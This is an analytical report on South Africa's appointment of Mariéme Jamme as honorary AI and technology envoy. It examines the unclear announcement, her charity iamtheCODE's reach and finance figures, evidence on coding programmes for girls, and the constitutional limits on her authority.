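# South Africa's appointment of Mariéme Jamme as special envoy for technology and AI

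## What South Africa announced

In early July 2026, South Africa's government announced that Mariéme Jamme was its Special Envoy for Technology and Artificial Intelligence, an honorary post. A special envoy represents a government on one subject or to one country, and usually comes from outside the regular diplomatic service. Jamme, a Senegalese-born technology entrepreneur, founded and runs iamtheCODE, a charity that teaches coding and other digital skills to girls and women.

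The office of Sindisiwe Chikunga, the minister in the Presidency for women, youth and persons with disabilities, announced the post. National AI policy, however, belongs to another ministry, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies under Solly Malatsi, which published a draft policy in April 2026 and later withdrew it because the reference list contained fictitious sources. The press accounts of Jamme's appointment quote only Chikunga, her department and Jamme.

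### The sequence of events

According to Chikunga's ministry (the women's department), the appointment was first announced at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual business and policy meeting in China, which ran from 23 to 25 June 2026. The department issued a written statement on 4 July. The fullest account of the statement is *South Africa appoints Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* (2026), which SAnews, the government's news agency, published on 6 July. In the trade press, ITWeb published *SA appoints special envoy for AI and tech* (2026) on 7 July, and Bizcommunity published *South Africa names Mariéme Jamme as AI special envoy* at about the same time.

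The written statement came nine days after the meeting ended. Neither SAnews nor ITWeb explains the gap. They also don't give the day or session of the announcement in China, or name the person who made it. SAnews attributes the announcement to the minister's office, so it is unclear whether Chikunga herself was there.

South Africa's Cabinet met in the interval, on 1 July. The South African Government's *Full Statement on the Cabinet meeting of 1 July 2026* (2026) has an item on China, which covers only Deputy President Paul Mashatile's working visit there from 20 to 26 June, the same week as Summer Davos. The statement also lists many appointments, from the chief executive of the Central Energy Fund to the alternate members of a mine safety council, and includes a representative to the Lesotho Highlands Water Commission, a body shared with another state. Jamme is not on the list. Her absence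 is not conclusive, since an honorary adviser may not need Cabinet's approval, and Cabinet could have discussed her at another meeting. But the public evidence for the appointment begins with a single ministry's announcement, with no published Cabinet decision to support it.

News of the envoy's appointment broke on a day when governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. The session was scheduled for 6 and 7 July, according to SABC News' *UN Global Dialogue on AI will write the rules*. The women's department wrote that governments, investors and others were stepping up "global dialogue on artificial intelligence", in lower case. SAnews did not mention Geneva or report whether Jamme would go.

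### The role and its stated duties

Her full title covers both technology and AI, though most headlines mentioned only AI. The role is "honorary, strategic and non-executive". SAnews and ITWeb both use those exact adjectives, so the phrase almost certainly comes from the department's own statement. "Non-executive" ordinarily means that she does not run anything, though what it implies for her legal powers is a separate matter.

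Within that role Jamme is to serve as South Africa's "global representative and adviser" on three subjects:

- technology diplomacy, meaning a government's dealings with other states, international bodies and technology companies about technology
- responsible AI governance, which the department did not define, and which usually refers to the rules and institutions that are supposed to keep AI systems safe, fair and accountable
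- digital inclusion, or giving people who lack access, devices or skills the means to use digital technology and benefit from it

The department made Jamme both a representative, who presents the government's position to outsiders, and an adviser, who tells the government what that position should be and may do so entirely in private. It did not say which person or body she will advise. Chikunga is the obvious candidate, but the wording could equally mean the President or the whole government.

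Jamme's listed duties are wider than the three subjects. According to SAnews, she will support South Africa's engagement with governments, multilateral institutions, academia, investors and industry leaders. She will focus on technology diplomacy, workforce readiness (preparing people for jobs that new technology changes), innovation ecosystems (the start-ups, universities and funders that together produce new technology) and strategic partnerships. Those partnerships are meant to serve the country's development priorities and the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. Much of this is economic promotion. The description is broad enough that an envoy could spend her whole term either introducing investors to South African start-ups or working on UN texts about AI safety.

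The two accounts also differ slightly on how directly Jamme would deal with these parties. In SAnews's version, her responsibilities include "supporting" South Africa's engagement with all of them, which describes someone who helps officials do their work. ITWeb shortened the passage, and in its version she engages the parties herself, including foreign governments. SAnews has the longer text and is probably closer to the original, so its more modest description of her role is safer to rely on.

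### The reasons given

The women's department tied the appointment to its mandate to advance the socio-economic empowerment, inclusion and rights of the three groups in its name. This partly explains why the ministry has an AI envoy, since it treats AI as a question of who gets to take part in the economy. The department also said that the future of AI "cannot be shaped by only a handful of countries or institutions". It wanted African expertise, priorities and "lived experiences" to count when others write international AI policy.

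Minister Chikunga said the appointment reflects a commitment to "ethical, inclusive and human-centred artificial intelligence" and is also meant to strengthen South Africa's leadership in technology diplomacy. She said Jamme's experience in digital transformation, innovation and skills development, and her commitment to communities in Africa and beyond, would help the government "build strategic partnerships that advance our national priorities".

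Jamme said AI is redefining power, productivity and possibility worldwide, and warned that technology without ethics, inclusion and human dignity could widen inequality. She called the post an opportunity to "strengthen Africa's contribution to global AI governance" and ensure that innovation brings lasting prosperity to women, young people and underserved communities.

These statements of purpose are very general, and they come from the two people with most reason to speak well of the appointment. Neither woman, as quoted, mentioned a negotiation Jamme would join, a partnership she was to secure or a number of people she was to reach. Chikunga spoke of national priorities and South Africa's leadership, while Jamme, apart from thanking the government, spoke of Africa. The two aims are often compatible, but South Africa can only authorise Jamme to speak for South Africa, and other African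 governments have had no say in choosing her.

### Dalian or Tianjin?

The two main accounts place the announcement in different Chinese cities. SAnews reported that it was made at a gathering called "AMC Davos 2026" in Tianjin, and Bizcommunity repeated that wording. ITWeb, citing the same department, reported that it was made at the 17th Annual Meeting of the New Champions in Dalian.

Summer Davos is officially called the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, with "new champions" meaning fast-growing companies. According to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'Summer Davos'?* (2026), the Forum is best known for its January meeting in Davos, Switzerland, which deals with the year ahead. In 2007 it set up a second meeting with the Chinese government, with a ten-year outlook and more attention to emerging economies and new technology. Dalian hosted the first one, and the event has since alternated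 between Dalian and Tianjin.

Dalian hosted Summer Davos in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Gather in Dalian for Summer Davos to Unlock Innovation* (2026) gives the dates as 23 to 25 June and the expected attendance as more than 1,700 leaders from over 90 countries. Xinhua's opening-day report, *China's appeal grows at Summer Davos with innovation, green development surging* (2026), has a Dalian dateline. Tianjin hosted the 2025 meeting from 24 to 26 June (World Economic Forum, 2025).

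Tianjin did hold another Davos-branded event in 2026, but it is probably not the one SAnews meant. The city government and the Forum co-hosted a Global Business Leaders Roundtable there, which AmCham China, the American business chamber, advertised to its members for 25 and 26 March. That was more than three months before the department's statement, which makes it a poor match for a "recent" gathering, and its name does not resemble "AMC Davos". No separate event in Tianjin in June has come to light.

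Tianjin did, however, send a delegation to Dalian. *Tianjin Night Shines at Summer Davos 2026* (2026), from the Tianjin development zone TEDA, describes a promotional evening the city held in Dalian on 23 June. TEDA's *Tianjin Showcases Smart Economy Vision at Summer Davos 2026* (2026) reports that the city held a reception the next day for more than 120 guests from over 30 countries and regions, with AI governance among the topics. If someone announced Jamme's appointment at one of these events, a press officer could easily have written "Tianjin" afterwards. This is a guess, and there is no evidence that Jamme or Chikunga's staff attended either event. More simply, somebody may have reused the previous year's city. "AMC" also looks like a slip, because the Forum's abbreviation is AMNC.

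Dalian is the correct city on this evidence, unless it turns out that the department meant an unreported June event. It is harder to tell which of the two cities the department's statement named. ITWeb linked the meeting's name to the Forum's own web page, so its staff may have checked the location and corrected it.

An error about the location, if there is one, does not affect the appointment's validity. The Forum calls itself an organisation for public-private cooperation, and the World Economic Forum's *17th Annual Meeting of the New Champions in Dalian* (2026) describes the event as a "platform for dialogue and action". The Forum has no power to appoint anyone to a South African post. Companies and governments have long used the meeting to publicise their own decisions, as South Africa did with Jamme's appointment. Citibank announced there in 2011 that it was returning to Dalian after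 84 years, and China's then premier, Li Keqiang, launched an entrepreneurship initiative at the 2014 meeting. The World Economic Forum's *Lady Marieme Jamme*, her profile on its website, lists her as one of its Young Global Leaders and as a founding member of the council for its Reskilling Revolution, a programme that aims to retrain a billion people by 2030. Those ties may help explain the choice of venue, but they do not make her the Forum's envoy or nominee.

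### What the department has not disclosed

Governments normally settle the practical side of such a post in terms of reference, a document that sets out its duties, length, reporting line and budget. No terms of reference for Jamme's post had come to light by early December 2026. The accounts of the July statement leave these points open:

- The start date. She could have taken up the post in June, on 4 July or later.
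- The length of the term, and whether it ends if Chikunga leaves her ministry.
- The budget. Even an unpaid envoy has to fly to meetings, and it makes a difference whether the department, a conference host or Jamme's own charity buys the ticket.
- Staff. A representative needs briefing on what South Africa's position actually is, and it is unclear which officials would do that.
- The reporting line. Chikunga's office made the announcement, but neither SAnews nor ITWeb says that Jamme reports to her.
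- The selection process, including whether the government advertised the post or considered anybody else.

The accounts also leave out how the post fits with her other work. SAnews describes her as the current chief executive of iamtheCODE, and according to her Forum profile she also set up Accur8Global to advise governments on AI ethics, risks and governance. An envoy who meets governments and investors on South Africa's behalf may well be meeting possible clients or donors of her own. Such overlaps are common in honorary posts and are ordinarily handled by steps such as publishing a declaration of interests. South Africa was more open when President Cyril Ramaphosa named the businessman Mcebisi Jonas as envoy to the United States. The Presidency published a statement in which Ramaphosa called Jonas "my Special Envoy" and said that Jonas would remain chairman of the telecoms company MTN.

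The women's department's original statement on Jamme might contain the missing details, but no copy seems to be available on the department's website. Less than two weeks later, the department posted a notice of another appointment, *Minister Chikunga appoints Dr Praveena Sukhraj-Ely as Acting Director-General* (2026). That notice is also full of praise and omits the start date and length of term, so the gaps in Jamme's case could be a habit of the press office rather than deliberate. They matter more in her case because the department has not pointed to any rules that cover its envoy. A director-general, the most senior official in a South African department, is covered by general public-service rules whether or not a press release mentions them.

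## Mariéme Jamme's record and the evidence on teaching girls to code

No terms of reference have been published, so Jamme's past work is the best guide to what she might do as envoy. Most of it is in business development, advocacy and digital education. According to the official biography that SAnews printed with the announcement, she has advised governments, multilateral organisations, investors and companies for more than two decades. The biography doesn't name any of them, but other records provide some details.

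### Career and South African ties

Jamme is a French-British businesswoman from Dakar, Senegal. She built her career in the United Kingdom, where she worked for several banks and then in business roles at Oracle and Microsoft. In 2007 she founded SpotOne Global Solutions, which helped technology companies enter markets in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia. She also co-founded Africa Gathering, a forum for entrepreneurs and development experts.

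In 2013 Jamme joined the advisory council of 4Afrika, Microsoft's programme for African start-ups, and in 2017 she joined the board of the World Wide Web Foundation, which campaigned for an open web. At the 2017 Global Goals Awards, run by UNICEF and the Gates Foundation, she won an innovation prize for supporting girls and young women.

Her experience in AI policy is harder to establish. It rests mainly on her advisory firm, Accur8Global, whose field is very close to one of her three subjects as envoy. *Lady Mariéme Jamme*, a profile from the Qatari education initiative WISE, describes the firm in a single sentence. No government client, published advice or policy that the firm helped to write has been found.

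Her documented ties to South Africa are through the charity iamtheCODE. In January 2018 Ian Russell, then chief executive of the South African technology company BCX, joined it as a board adviser. Engineering News' *BCX CEO appointed to iamtheCODE board* also reports that BCX had put more than R100 million into skills programmes over the previous year, but the two programmes it names, WeThinkCode and the Explore Data Science Academy, are separate from iamtheCODE. Basetsana Kumalo, a South African businesswoman, now sits on the charity's advisory board.

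Jamme has also worked in South Africa herself, on a small scale. On a visit described in iamtheCODE's *South Africa Tour July 2024*, she ran an AI workshop in Johannesburg with the social enterprise RLabs for just over 70 girls, then toured three schools and met more than 100 students. One of the schools, Wendywood High School, had taken part in an iamtheCODE project the year before.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, iamtheCODE (2025) announced that it had signed a partnership agreement with the women's department, which announced Jamme as envoy nine months later.

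### How iamtheCODE works

iamtheCODE dates its founding to 2015 and has been a registered charity in England and Wales since June 2020. Its goal is to produce one million women and girl coders by 2030. It teaches what it calls STEAMD, meaning science, technology, engineering, arts, mathematics and design, mainly to girls in poor or crisis-affected communities.

iamtheCODE's basic unit is the digital club, which typically runs for 12 weeks and teaches girls to code and apply their skills to the Sustainable Development Goals. The charity describes the teaching as a mix of instruction and self-directed work. One of its models is the "Hole-in-the-Wall" experiments of the education researcher Sugata Mitra, who gave Indian children a computer and let them work out how to use it without a teacher. The charity also offers its lesson plans to anyone who wants to start a club. This is a cheap way to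 expand, but it makes quality hard to check, since a club could be anything from a well-equipped classroom with a trained teacher to a few borrowed laptops.

The charity also runs lighter activities alongside the clubs. Volunteers from companies such as Salesforce mentor girls for 12 weeks on digital skills, CV writing and job interviews. The charity holds hackathons, in which teams build a project within a time limit, and offers a learning platform with 65,000 free courses. The platform relies on outside providers such as Coursera for its courses. The charity also runs wellbeing clubs and serves meals in refugee camps and slums.

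iamtheCODE's most substantial work seems to be in Kakuma, a large refugee camp in Kenya. In *From Refugee Camp to AI Creator*, published in May 2025 on the website of the Mastercard Foundation, one of its funders, Jamme reported that iamtheCODE had reached 6,730 girls in 13 schools there, trained 60 teachers and served 370,928 meals. An outsider could check these figures by visiting the schools. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, which works with iamtheCODE, adds that graduates report longer schooling, better wellbeing and higher ambitions for further study. This is encouraging, but it relies on graduates' own accounts, and girls who dropped out might have answered differently.

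For comparison, the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *A vocational digital skills course in Kakuma refugee camp* describes a pilot of another course in the camp, with 100 hours over 10 weeks for learners aged 16 to 25, covering skills such as making media and websites. Readers need the number of hours to know how much teaching each learner was meant to get, because "twelve weeks" could mean an hour on Saturdays or a full-time course.

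### What the headline numbers count

The official biography describes iamtheCODE as operating in "nearly 90 countries". The charity's own figures for people are larger and less consistent:

- In May 2025 Jamme wrote that it had reached over 150,000 young women and girls.
- In September 2025 the charity announced that it had "transformed more than 550,000 lives" and reached 150,000 learners in 88 countries.
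- In iamtheCODE's *Annual Reports and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31st May 2025* (2025), the trustees reported that it had "trained and exposed" over 550,000 young women and girls in 89 countries.

The two totals might be compatible if the 150,000 took lessons and the other 400,000 benefited in some other way, for example by attending one of the charity's 900 events and virtual meetings. But the trustees called all 550,000 "learners". A count of girls "trained and exposed" also includes both those who finished a 12-week course and those who heard a talk. iamtheCODE does not publish how many girls completed a course, how many can now write a working program, or how many have a technology job. Without those figures, nobody can measure its progress towards a million coders.

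The country count is also loose. Our Today's *Jamaica becomes 89th country to launch UN endorsed iamtheCODE youth empowerment initiative* covered a press launch in Kingston, where the education minister spoke of clubs that Jamaica was still building out. A country can evidently join the list when the programme starts there. Open Charities' *IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION*, a page that republishes British charity data, lists only Kenya, England and Wales as the charity's area of operation. Charities often let such entries go out of date, so the organisation may also work elsewhere, but the entry suggests that its regular operations are much more concentrated than "nearly 90 countries" implies.

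No outside evaluation of the programme has come to light. The closest is iamtheCODE's ten-year review, *The Socio-economic Value of Girls' Education* (2025), which the Business and Technology University in Georgia researched. iamtheCODE wrote that the university's researchers had "validated the findings". But the university is a partner of the charity and supports its AI institute in Georgia, so it has an interest in a good result. The review's data and testimonies may well be useful, but they cannot replace an independent study.

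### The charity's money

iamtheCODE is a small organisation. In the year to 31 May 2025 it had an income of £268,212, down from £375,114 the year before, and it spent £232,110. It had six self-employed consultants, who cost £67,649, and no salaried staff. Jamme, who is a trustee as well as chief executive, received £26,560 of fees for her services, which is hardly a lavish sum.

Travel and subsistence was the largest cost, at £87,641, or 38% of all spending. Getting people to and from a camp in northern Kenya is expensive, and £76,318 of the total came from money that donors had earmarked for particular purposes, so the figure is less surprising than it may look for a charity that teaches coding. The accounts also list £58 for "training costs". Charities normally use such a line for training their own people, so it would be unfair to treat it as the amount spent on teaching girls.

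An independent examiner reviewed the accounts and found nothing to bring to the trustees' attention. British law allows charities of this size to have an independent examination, which is a lighter check than an audit. The examiner had no reason to verify the number of girls taught, so a clean report on the accounts is not evidence for the figure of 550,000. The charity's filing record is mostly good, although the Charity Commission's official register entry, *IAMTHECODE FOUNDATION*, at one point showed the accounts for the year to May 2024 as 80 days overdue.

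The charity spent about £827,000 in total from June 2020 to May 2025. That is about £1.50 per person for the headline figure of 550,000 people, or £5.50 for the figure of 150,000. Some of those people came before 2020, and the accounts leave out the value of volunteers' time and may also leave out free course licences from companies. The true cost per girl was therefore higher, and a low figure does not make the claim false. But £1.50 would cover little of a 12-week course, so most of the people in the larger total must have had contact that was brief, online or paid for by somebody else.

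### The 600,000 licences

The National Youth Development Agency (NYDA), a public body, has made the most ambitious claim about iamtheCODE's work in South Africa. The agency sent five people to New York in September 2025 at the invitation of Chikunga's ministry. After the *Sunday World* newspaper questioned the cost, the agency said the trip had produced a partnership with iamtheCODE, which the ministry had facilitated (Mkwananzi, 2026, *NYDA defends R1 million New York trip as "strategic investment" in youth skills*).

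NYDA (2026) promised that the partnership would give 600,000 young South Africans free training in AI, coding and data science, and valued each training licence at $9,000. It called this return "concrete and measurable". At that price, the licences would be worth $5.4 billion in total, but the charity offering them has an annual income of about £250,000. The $9,000 is most likely a list price for access to a large online catalogue. Adding a user to such a catalogue costs the provider almost nothing, and users benefit only if they log in.

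The figure of 600,000 was also already in use. In November 2025 iamtheCODE announced a partnership with the foundation of Equity Group, a Kenyan bank. According to Citizen Digital's *Equity Group, iamtheCODE partner to empower 600,000 African youth with digital skills*, the bank's chief executive, James Mwangi, said the charity was providing 600,000 licences, enough for as many young people. Those licences were for Africa as a whole. Neither NYDA nor the bank explained whether South Africa's 600,000 are additional or the same ones.

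Either way, the number promised is larger than the total number of people iamtheCODE says it has trained or exposed anywhere in ten years. No count of South Africans who have activated a licence or finished a course had come to light by early December 2026. This is the easiest part of Jamme's South African record to test, because NYDA, the implementing partner, could publish both numbers at any time.

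### The need in South Africa

South Africa has a youth unemployment problem for such programmes to address. SAnews' *Chikunga calls for intensified action to tackle youth unemployment* (2026) gives a rate of 43.8% for the last quarter of 2025, down from 44.6% a year earlier. The improvement is weaker than it looks, because the number of unemployed young people fell by 172,000 but the number with jobs rose by only 44,000. The other 128,000, in net terms, left the labour force, for instance because they gave up looking for work, went back to study or grew too old to count as young.

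The department did not break down the rate by sex in that statement. South Africa's official surveys have for years shown higher unemployment among women than men, so the average probably understates unemployment among the young women iamtheCODE serves.

The available figures on technology jobs are international. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Calls for inclusive digital future for young women* that women make up less than a third of the world's science, technology, engineering and mathematics workforce. TechAfrica News' *Vodacom's #CodeLikeAGirl Trains 10,000 Girls in Coding Across South Africa* (2025) cites a UNESCO estimate that women hold 22% of such jobs in the G20, the group of large economies that includes South Africa, and about one in ten of the leadership positions. More coding courses do not automatically change this. In the United States, women's participation in computer science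 fell from 37% in 1995 to 22% in 2022, according to the *Girls Who Code Impact Evaluation Study* by AIR, a research institute that evaluated one of the best-known American programmes.

In a September 2026 speech reported in SAnews' *Call for inclusive approach to AI revolution* (2026), Mmapaseka Steve Letsike, Chikunga's deputy minister, described three levels of digital inclusion. The first is connection, or getting online. The second is capability, which determines what people can do online. The third is "command", the power to build technology, own it and help set its rules. She warned that a household can have Wi-Fi and still be excluded from the economy, and that "automation can inherit a gender" when AI systems learn from biased data.

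This framework is sensible, but Letsike's department would need figures to use it. At least in that report, she did not say how many South African women or disabled people are online, what they can do there, or how many women hold jobs that AI could take over. Without baseline figures, the government will not be able to show that its envoy has improved anything.

iamtheCODE's own work is mostly about capability. It also covers only part of the department's constituency. The trustees' latest annual report does not mention any programme for disabled people, whose needs are often technical and specific: a blind student, for example, needs a coding environment that works with a screen reader. Jamme may care a great deal about this, but her published record does not show that she has worked on it.

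### What other South African programmes publish

iamtheCODE is far from alone in preferring counts of participants. The figures below come from the organisers or their partners.

| Programme | Participants in South Africa | Length | Published job results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodacom's Code Like a Girl | Over 10,000 since 2017, including 3,446 in 2024 | About a week | No total, but "many" alumni have joined Vodacom's bursary and early-career schemes |
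| African Girls Can Code | 40 at the 2023 camp in Polokwane | 10 days | Individual stories |
| iamtheCODE's July 2024 visit | Over 70 at a workshop and over 100 in schools | A single visit | None |
| Honor and ACT's Girls in ICT Day, 2026 | 40 | One day | None |

Code Like a Girl, which the mobile operator Vodacom runs for girls aged 14 to 18 from poor communities, is by far the largest. It introduces them to the languages used to build web pages. In a week, a girl can make a simple page and find out whether she enjoys it. That may be just what a 15-year-old needs, but she would have to learn much more to get a job using these skills.

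African Girls Can Code is a continental scheme of UN Women, the African Union Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. UN Women's *Empowering South African girls for the digital age* (2023) describes the Polokwane camp. The scheme's target for all of Africa is at least 2,000 young women, far fewer than 550,000, but 2,000 people at ten-day residential camps could easily receive more teaching in total than a much larger number who attend a single event.

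Testimonies from the same scheme can mislead. UN Women's *Five ways African Girls Can Code is changing young women's lives* features a participant who had never used a computer before college and who, according to a caption, became "an IT student and robotics mentor" through the initiative. By her own account, she started college in January 2023, and she joined the programme in 2024. The camp may well have given her confidence and led to the mentoring, as she says, but she was already a student when she arrived.

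One South African organisation, the training academy WeThinkCode_, does publish a job figure. *WeThinkCode Students Deliver Digital Skills Training Through Income Backed Pathways* (2026) reports that a Johannesburg campus has produced 32 graduates, of whom 20 are employed. These numbers are much more useful than "thousands reached", even though they are small and the programme is not aimed specifically at girls. They still don't prove that the course works. The graduates' employment rate is 62.5%, compared with 56.2% for the young labour force, of which 43.8% is unemployed. The two groups are not strictly comparable, and the graduates may have better jobs than average, but the gap is small enough that it would be useful to know how similar applicants fared without the course.

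### From girls reached to jobs gained

Researchers use a comparison group to find out what similar applicants did without the course. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which more people apply than the course can take, a lottery decides who gets in, and researchers follow both groups. Because only chance separates the groups, a later difference in jobs or pay is probably due to the course. Comparing graduates with the general public is much less reliable, since people who finish a difficult course tend to be more determined already.

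*Can Job Training Decrease Women's Self-Defeating Biases?* (Kevin Croke, Markus Goldstein and Alaka Holla, 2017) reports on a Nigerian trial of a computer-skills programme for university graduates. After two years, those in the training group were 26% more likely to work in services that depend on information technology. However, the programme had no average effect on whether people had a job at all. Changing the kind of work people do may be valuable, but it would not have met a government's goal of cutting unemployment. As graduates, the participants were also much closer to the job market than a schoolgirl in a digital club.

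The following example, with invented numbers, traces a headline figure all the way to jobs:

1. A charity reaches 10,000 girls. Of these, 8,000 attend a talk or open an online account, and 2,000 enrol in a 12-week course.
2. Half of those who enrol finish, which makes 1,000 completions.
3. Two years after leaving school, 300 of the 1,000 have jobs.
4. In a closely matched group of 1,000 girls who did not take the course, 260 have jobs.
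5. The course has therefore added about 40 jobs, or one for every 250 girls reached.

The charity could truthfully advertise "10,000 girls reached" and "300 graduates in work", but both figures would be far from the number of jobs the course added, which is what matters to an economist. That number also depends heavily on steps that usually go unpublished. If 300 girls in the matched group had found jobs, the course would have added none. If all 10,000 girls had enrolled, with the same completion and job rates, it would have added 200. The same advertised figures are therefore consistent with anything from zero to 200 extra jobs. Even 200 might overstate the gain to the country, if some graduates took posts that other young people would have filled.

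A 14-year-old who joins a club this year shouldn't be in work two years from now, so it would be fairer to measure whether she can write a program, stays in school or chooses mathematics than whether she has a job. A study of these outcomes would also need a comparison group, but it would cost less than a study of employment. A charity with reserves of £658,619, nearly three years' spending, could probably afford a modest study of this kind.

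### Her record against the announced duties

Jamme's experience fits some of the envoy's duties well. She has spent about a decade persuading companies, foundations and UN agencies to support girls' digital education, and has kept an organisation going with very little money. Its partners have included Microsoft, Salesforce, UNICEF and the government of Kenya. The envoy is supposed to deal with investors and build partnerships, which requires these contacts and this stamina. She also knows what it takes to teach computing in a refugee camp. Few people in AI policy have that knowledge, and it is directly relevant to digital inclusion.

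Her record on workforce readiness is more mixed. She has plenty of experience starting training programmes, but no published evidence that they lead to jobs. That would matter if she advised the government on which programmes to fund, because an adviser used to counting people reached may recommend whichever programmes reach the most people.

Jamme's experience is a partial match for technology diplomacy. She has made agreements with public bodies in several countries and is at ease at international meetings. But negotiating a partnership for a charity is different from negotiating a text between states, where officials may argue for days over whether governments "shall" or "should" do something, and delegates have to defend positions they did not choose. There is no known record of Jamme negotiating a treaty, a UN resolution or a technical standard.

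Her record is thinnest on AI governance. Apart from the short description of Accur8Global, her documented work on AI consists of teaching and advocacy. In her essay for the Mastercard Foundation, she writes proudly that girls in Kakuma have built an "AI-powered doctor" to provide basic health education and mental wellness support. This is impressive as a student project, but a specialist in AI governance would want to know who had tested it for dangerous advice, what happens when a user is suicidal and where the health data goes. The essay does not address these questions, though a short piece for a funder's website is not the place for a safety assessment, and she may have asked them privately.

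None of this disqualifies her, since ambassadors often lack technical training and rely on specialists to brief them. A campaigner may also get African priorities heard where a lawyer would not. But South Africa would need to support her with experienced negotiators and AI researchers for the parts of the job she has not done before.

Jamme does have one unusually well-qualified colleague, Philip Thigo, who is Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology. iamtheCODE (2026) confirmed in February that he is its chairman. He also served on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ambassador Philip Thigo*. He can tell her how an envoy does the job, but he represents another government and cannot brief her on South Africa's position.

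Lack of time may limit Jamme's work as envoy as much as lack of expertise. In their 2025 report, iamtheCODE's trustees said the charity's largest risk was its dependence on Jamme, its chief executive, because she handles strategy, fundraising and much of the daily running. They had looked for a senior manager to share her work but found only short-term solutions. In February 2026 the charity appointed Davis Adieno, who has worked in government and development, as chief operating officer. The number of days a month Jamme can give to South Africa probably depends on how much of her work at the charity he can take over.

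## What authority the post carries

Jamme can advise, make introductions and present South African priorities abroad, but nothing published so far allows her to commit the country to an agreement or spend its money. The government describes the post as honorary and non-executive. An honorary post normally carries no salary, although the holder may claim expenses, and a non-executive normally cannot instruct officials, award contracts or decide policy. Neither word appears in South Africa's Foreign Service Act or in the legal provision on ministers' advisers, so her actual authority depends on who appointed her and what that person put in writing.

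### Who may represent South Africa

The President appoints "ambassadors, plenipotentiaries, and diplomatic and consular representatives" under section 84(2)(i) of the Constitution. A plenipotentiary has full authority to act for a government. According to *Constitutional mandate*, published by the Department of International Relations and Cooperation (DIRCO), South Africa's foreign ministry, the President is ultimately responsible for foreign policy, and the minister of international relations formulates and carries it out. DIRCO told Parliament in 2015 that the Constitution sets no criteria for choosing the heads of embassies and other missions, so Jamme's lack of diplomatic experience would not bar her even from an ambassador's post.

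Nobody has published a presidential decision appointing Jamme. President Ramaphosa may have approved the choice privately, or the minister, Chikunga, may have made it herself. If Chikunga did, Jamme represents the minister but is not a diplomatic representative, because section 84 of the Constitution gives ministers no power to appoint diplomats. The post could still be lawful, since a minister may ask an outsider to promote her department's work abroad, but foreign governments would have less reason to treat Jamme as speaking for South Africa.

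The *Foreign Service Act, 2019*, which the Government Gazette published in 2020, narrows the role further. It took effect in August 2022, according to the South African Government's *Foreign Service Act 26 of 2019*. The Act makes DIRCO responsible for "all diplomatic communications" with foreign states and international organisations, and defines the Foreign Service as South Africa's missions and the accredited people who work in them. Jamme is assigned to a subject rather than a mission, so she almost certainly isn't a member of the Foreign Service. She can talk to a foreign minister at a conference, but DIRCO would have to send that minister any formal proposal from South Africa.

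The Act also makes it a crime to do a diplomat's work while falsely claiming to belong to the Foreign Service. This poses little risk to an envoy who uses her own title openly, but it gives her a good reason to tell people exactly what the title means.

### Who may sign

Section 231 of the Constitution, in the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *General Provisions*, makes the national executive (the President and Cabinet) responsible for negotiating and signing all international agreements. An agreement normally binds South Africa only after both houses of Parliament approve it. Technical, administrative and executive agreements don't need that approval, nor do agreements that don't require ratification or accession (formal steps by which a state joins a treaty). The executive still has to present these exempt agreements to both houses.

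The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out who can represent a state in making a treaty. It defines "full powers" as a document in which a state names a person to negotiate a treaty, settle its text or agree to be bound by it on the state's behalf. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need the document. Ambassadors don't need it to settle the text of a treaty with their host country, and accredited delegates don't need it to settle the text of a treaty at their conference. Anyone else must produce full powers, unless the practice of the states involved or other circumstances show that those states didn't intend to require them.

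The *Model Instrument of Full Powers* is a short form with blanks for a person's name and title, the act she may perform, the treaty concerned, and the signature of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. It therefore authorises a particular act on a particular treaty. Jamme's title of "global representative" could not replace it. South Africa had publicly called her post non-executive, so another government could hardly argue that the circumstances made the form unnecessary.

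If she signed a treaty anyway, her signature would have no legal effect unless South Africa later confirmed it. South Africa never joined the Vienna Convention, but according to *General information* from the South African High Commission in London, the convention's rules still bind the country because they largely restate customary law.

An AI envoy is more likely to handle declarations of intent, looser documents in which governments record what they hope to do together. According to DIRCO's *FAQS*, these do not have to go through the constitutional procedure for treaties. But a document that obliges South Africa to open its health data to foreign researchers by a fixed date may well be a binding agreement even if it is called a declaration, so a lawyer should read it before anyone signs.

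### Is she a special adviser?

The announcement calls Jamme an adviser as well as a representative, so she might be one of Chikunga's special advisers. Section 12A of the *Public Service Act, 1994* lets ministers hire them on full-time or part-time contracts to advise on the minister's powers, help develop policy or perform other suitable tasks. The contract sets out duties, pay and length, and it cannot outlast the minister's term. According to IOL's *State sets out criteria for appointment of ministers, premiers’ special advisers*, a minister may have two full-time advisers, and Cabinet can allow two more. The minister for public service approves each adviser's pay level before the appointment but not the choice of person, according to that minister's reply to Parliament, carried by People's Assembly.

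The *Public Service Amendment Act, 2025* (2026) has since moved administrative powers from ministers to heads of department, so some of this procedure may have changed.

There is no evidence that Jamme has a special adviser's contract. The women's department did not use the term "special adviser", and the provision for such advisers deals with contracts and pay, so it fits an honorary post poorly, although it doesn't rule out a salary of zero. If she is a special adviser, she has a contract that lists her duties, and her term must end when Chikunga's does. She would still not be a diplomat, because Chikunga can only assign work that belongs to her own office, and that does not include conducting foreign relations.

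### The Jonas comparison

Mcebisi Jonas, a former deputy finance minister, became special envoy to the United States in April 2025. His title resembles Jamme's, but his authority was much clearer. Ramaphosa made him the "official representative of the President and the Government" and announced that he would "lead negotiations" (*Statement by President Cyril Ramaphosa on the appointment of his Special Envoy*).

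| | Mariéme Jamme | Mcebisi Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Appointer | "The South African government"; Chikunga's office made the announcement | President Ramaphosa, in his own statement |
| Mandate | Technology diplomacy, responsible AI governance and digital inclusion, worldwide | Diplomatic, trade and bilateral priorities with the United States |
| Stated powers | To represent, advise and support South Africa's engagement, without executive power | To represent the President and government officially and lead negotiations |
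| Outside roles | Chief executive of iamtheCODE; the announcement did not say how she would keep the roles apart | Chairman of MTN; the President said he would keep the post |

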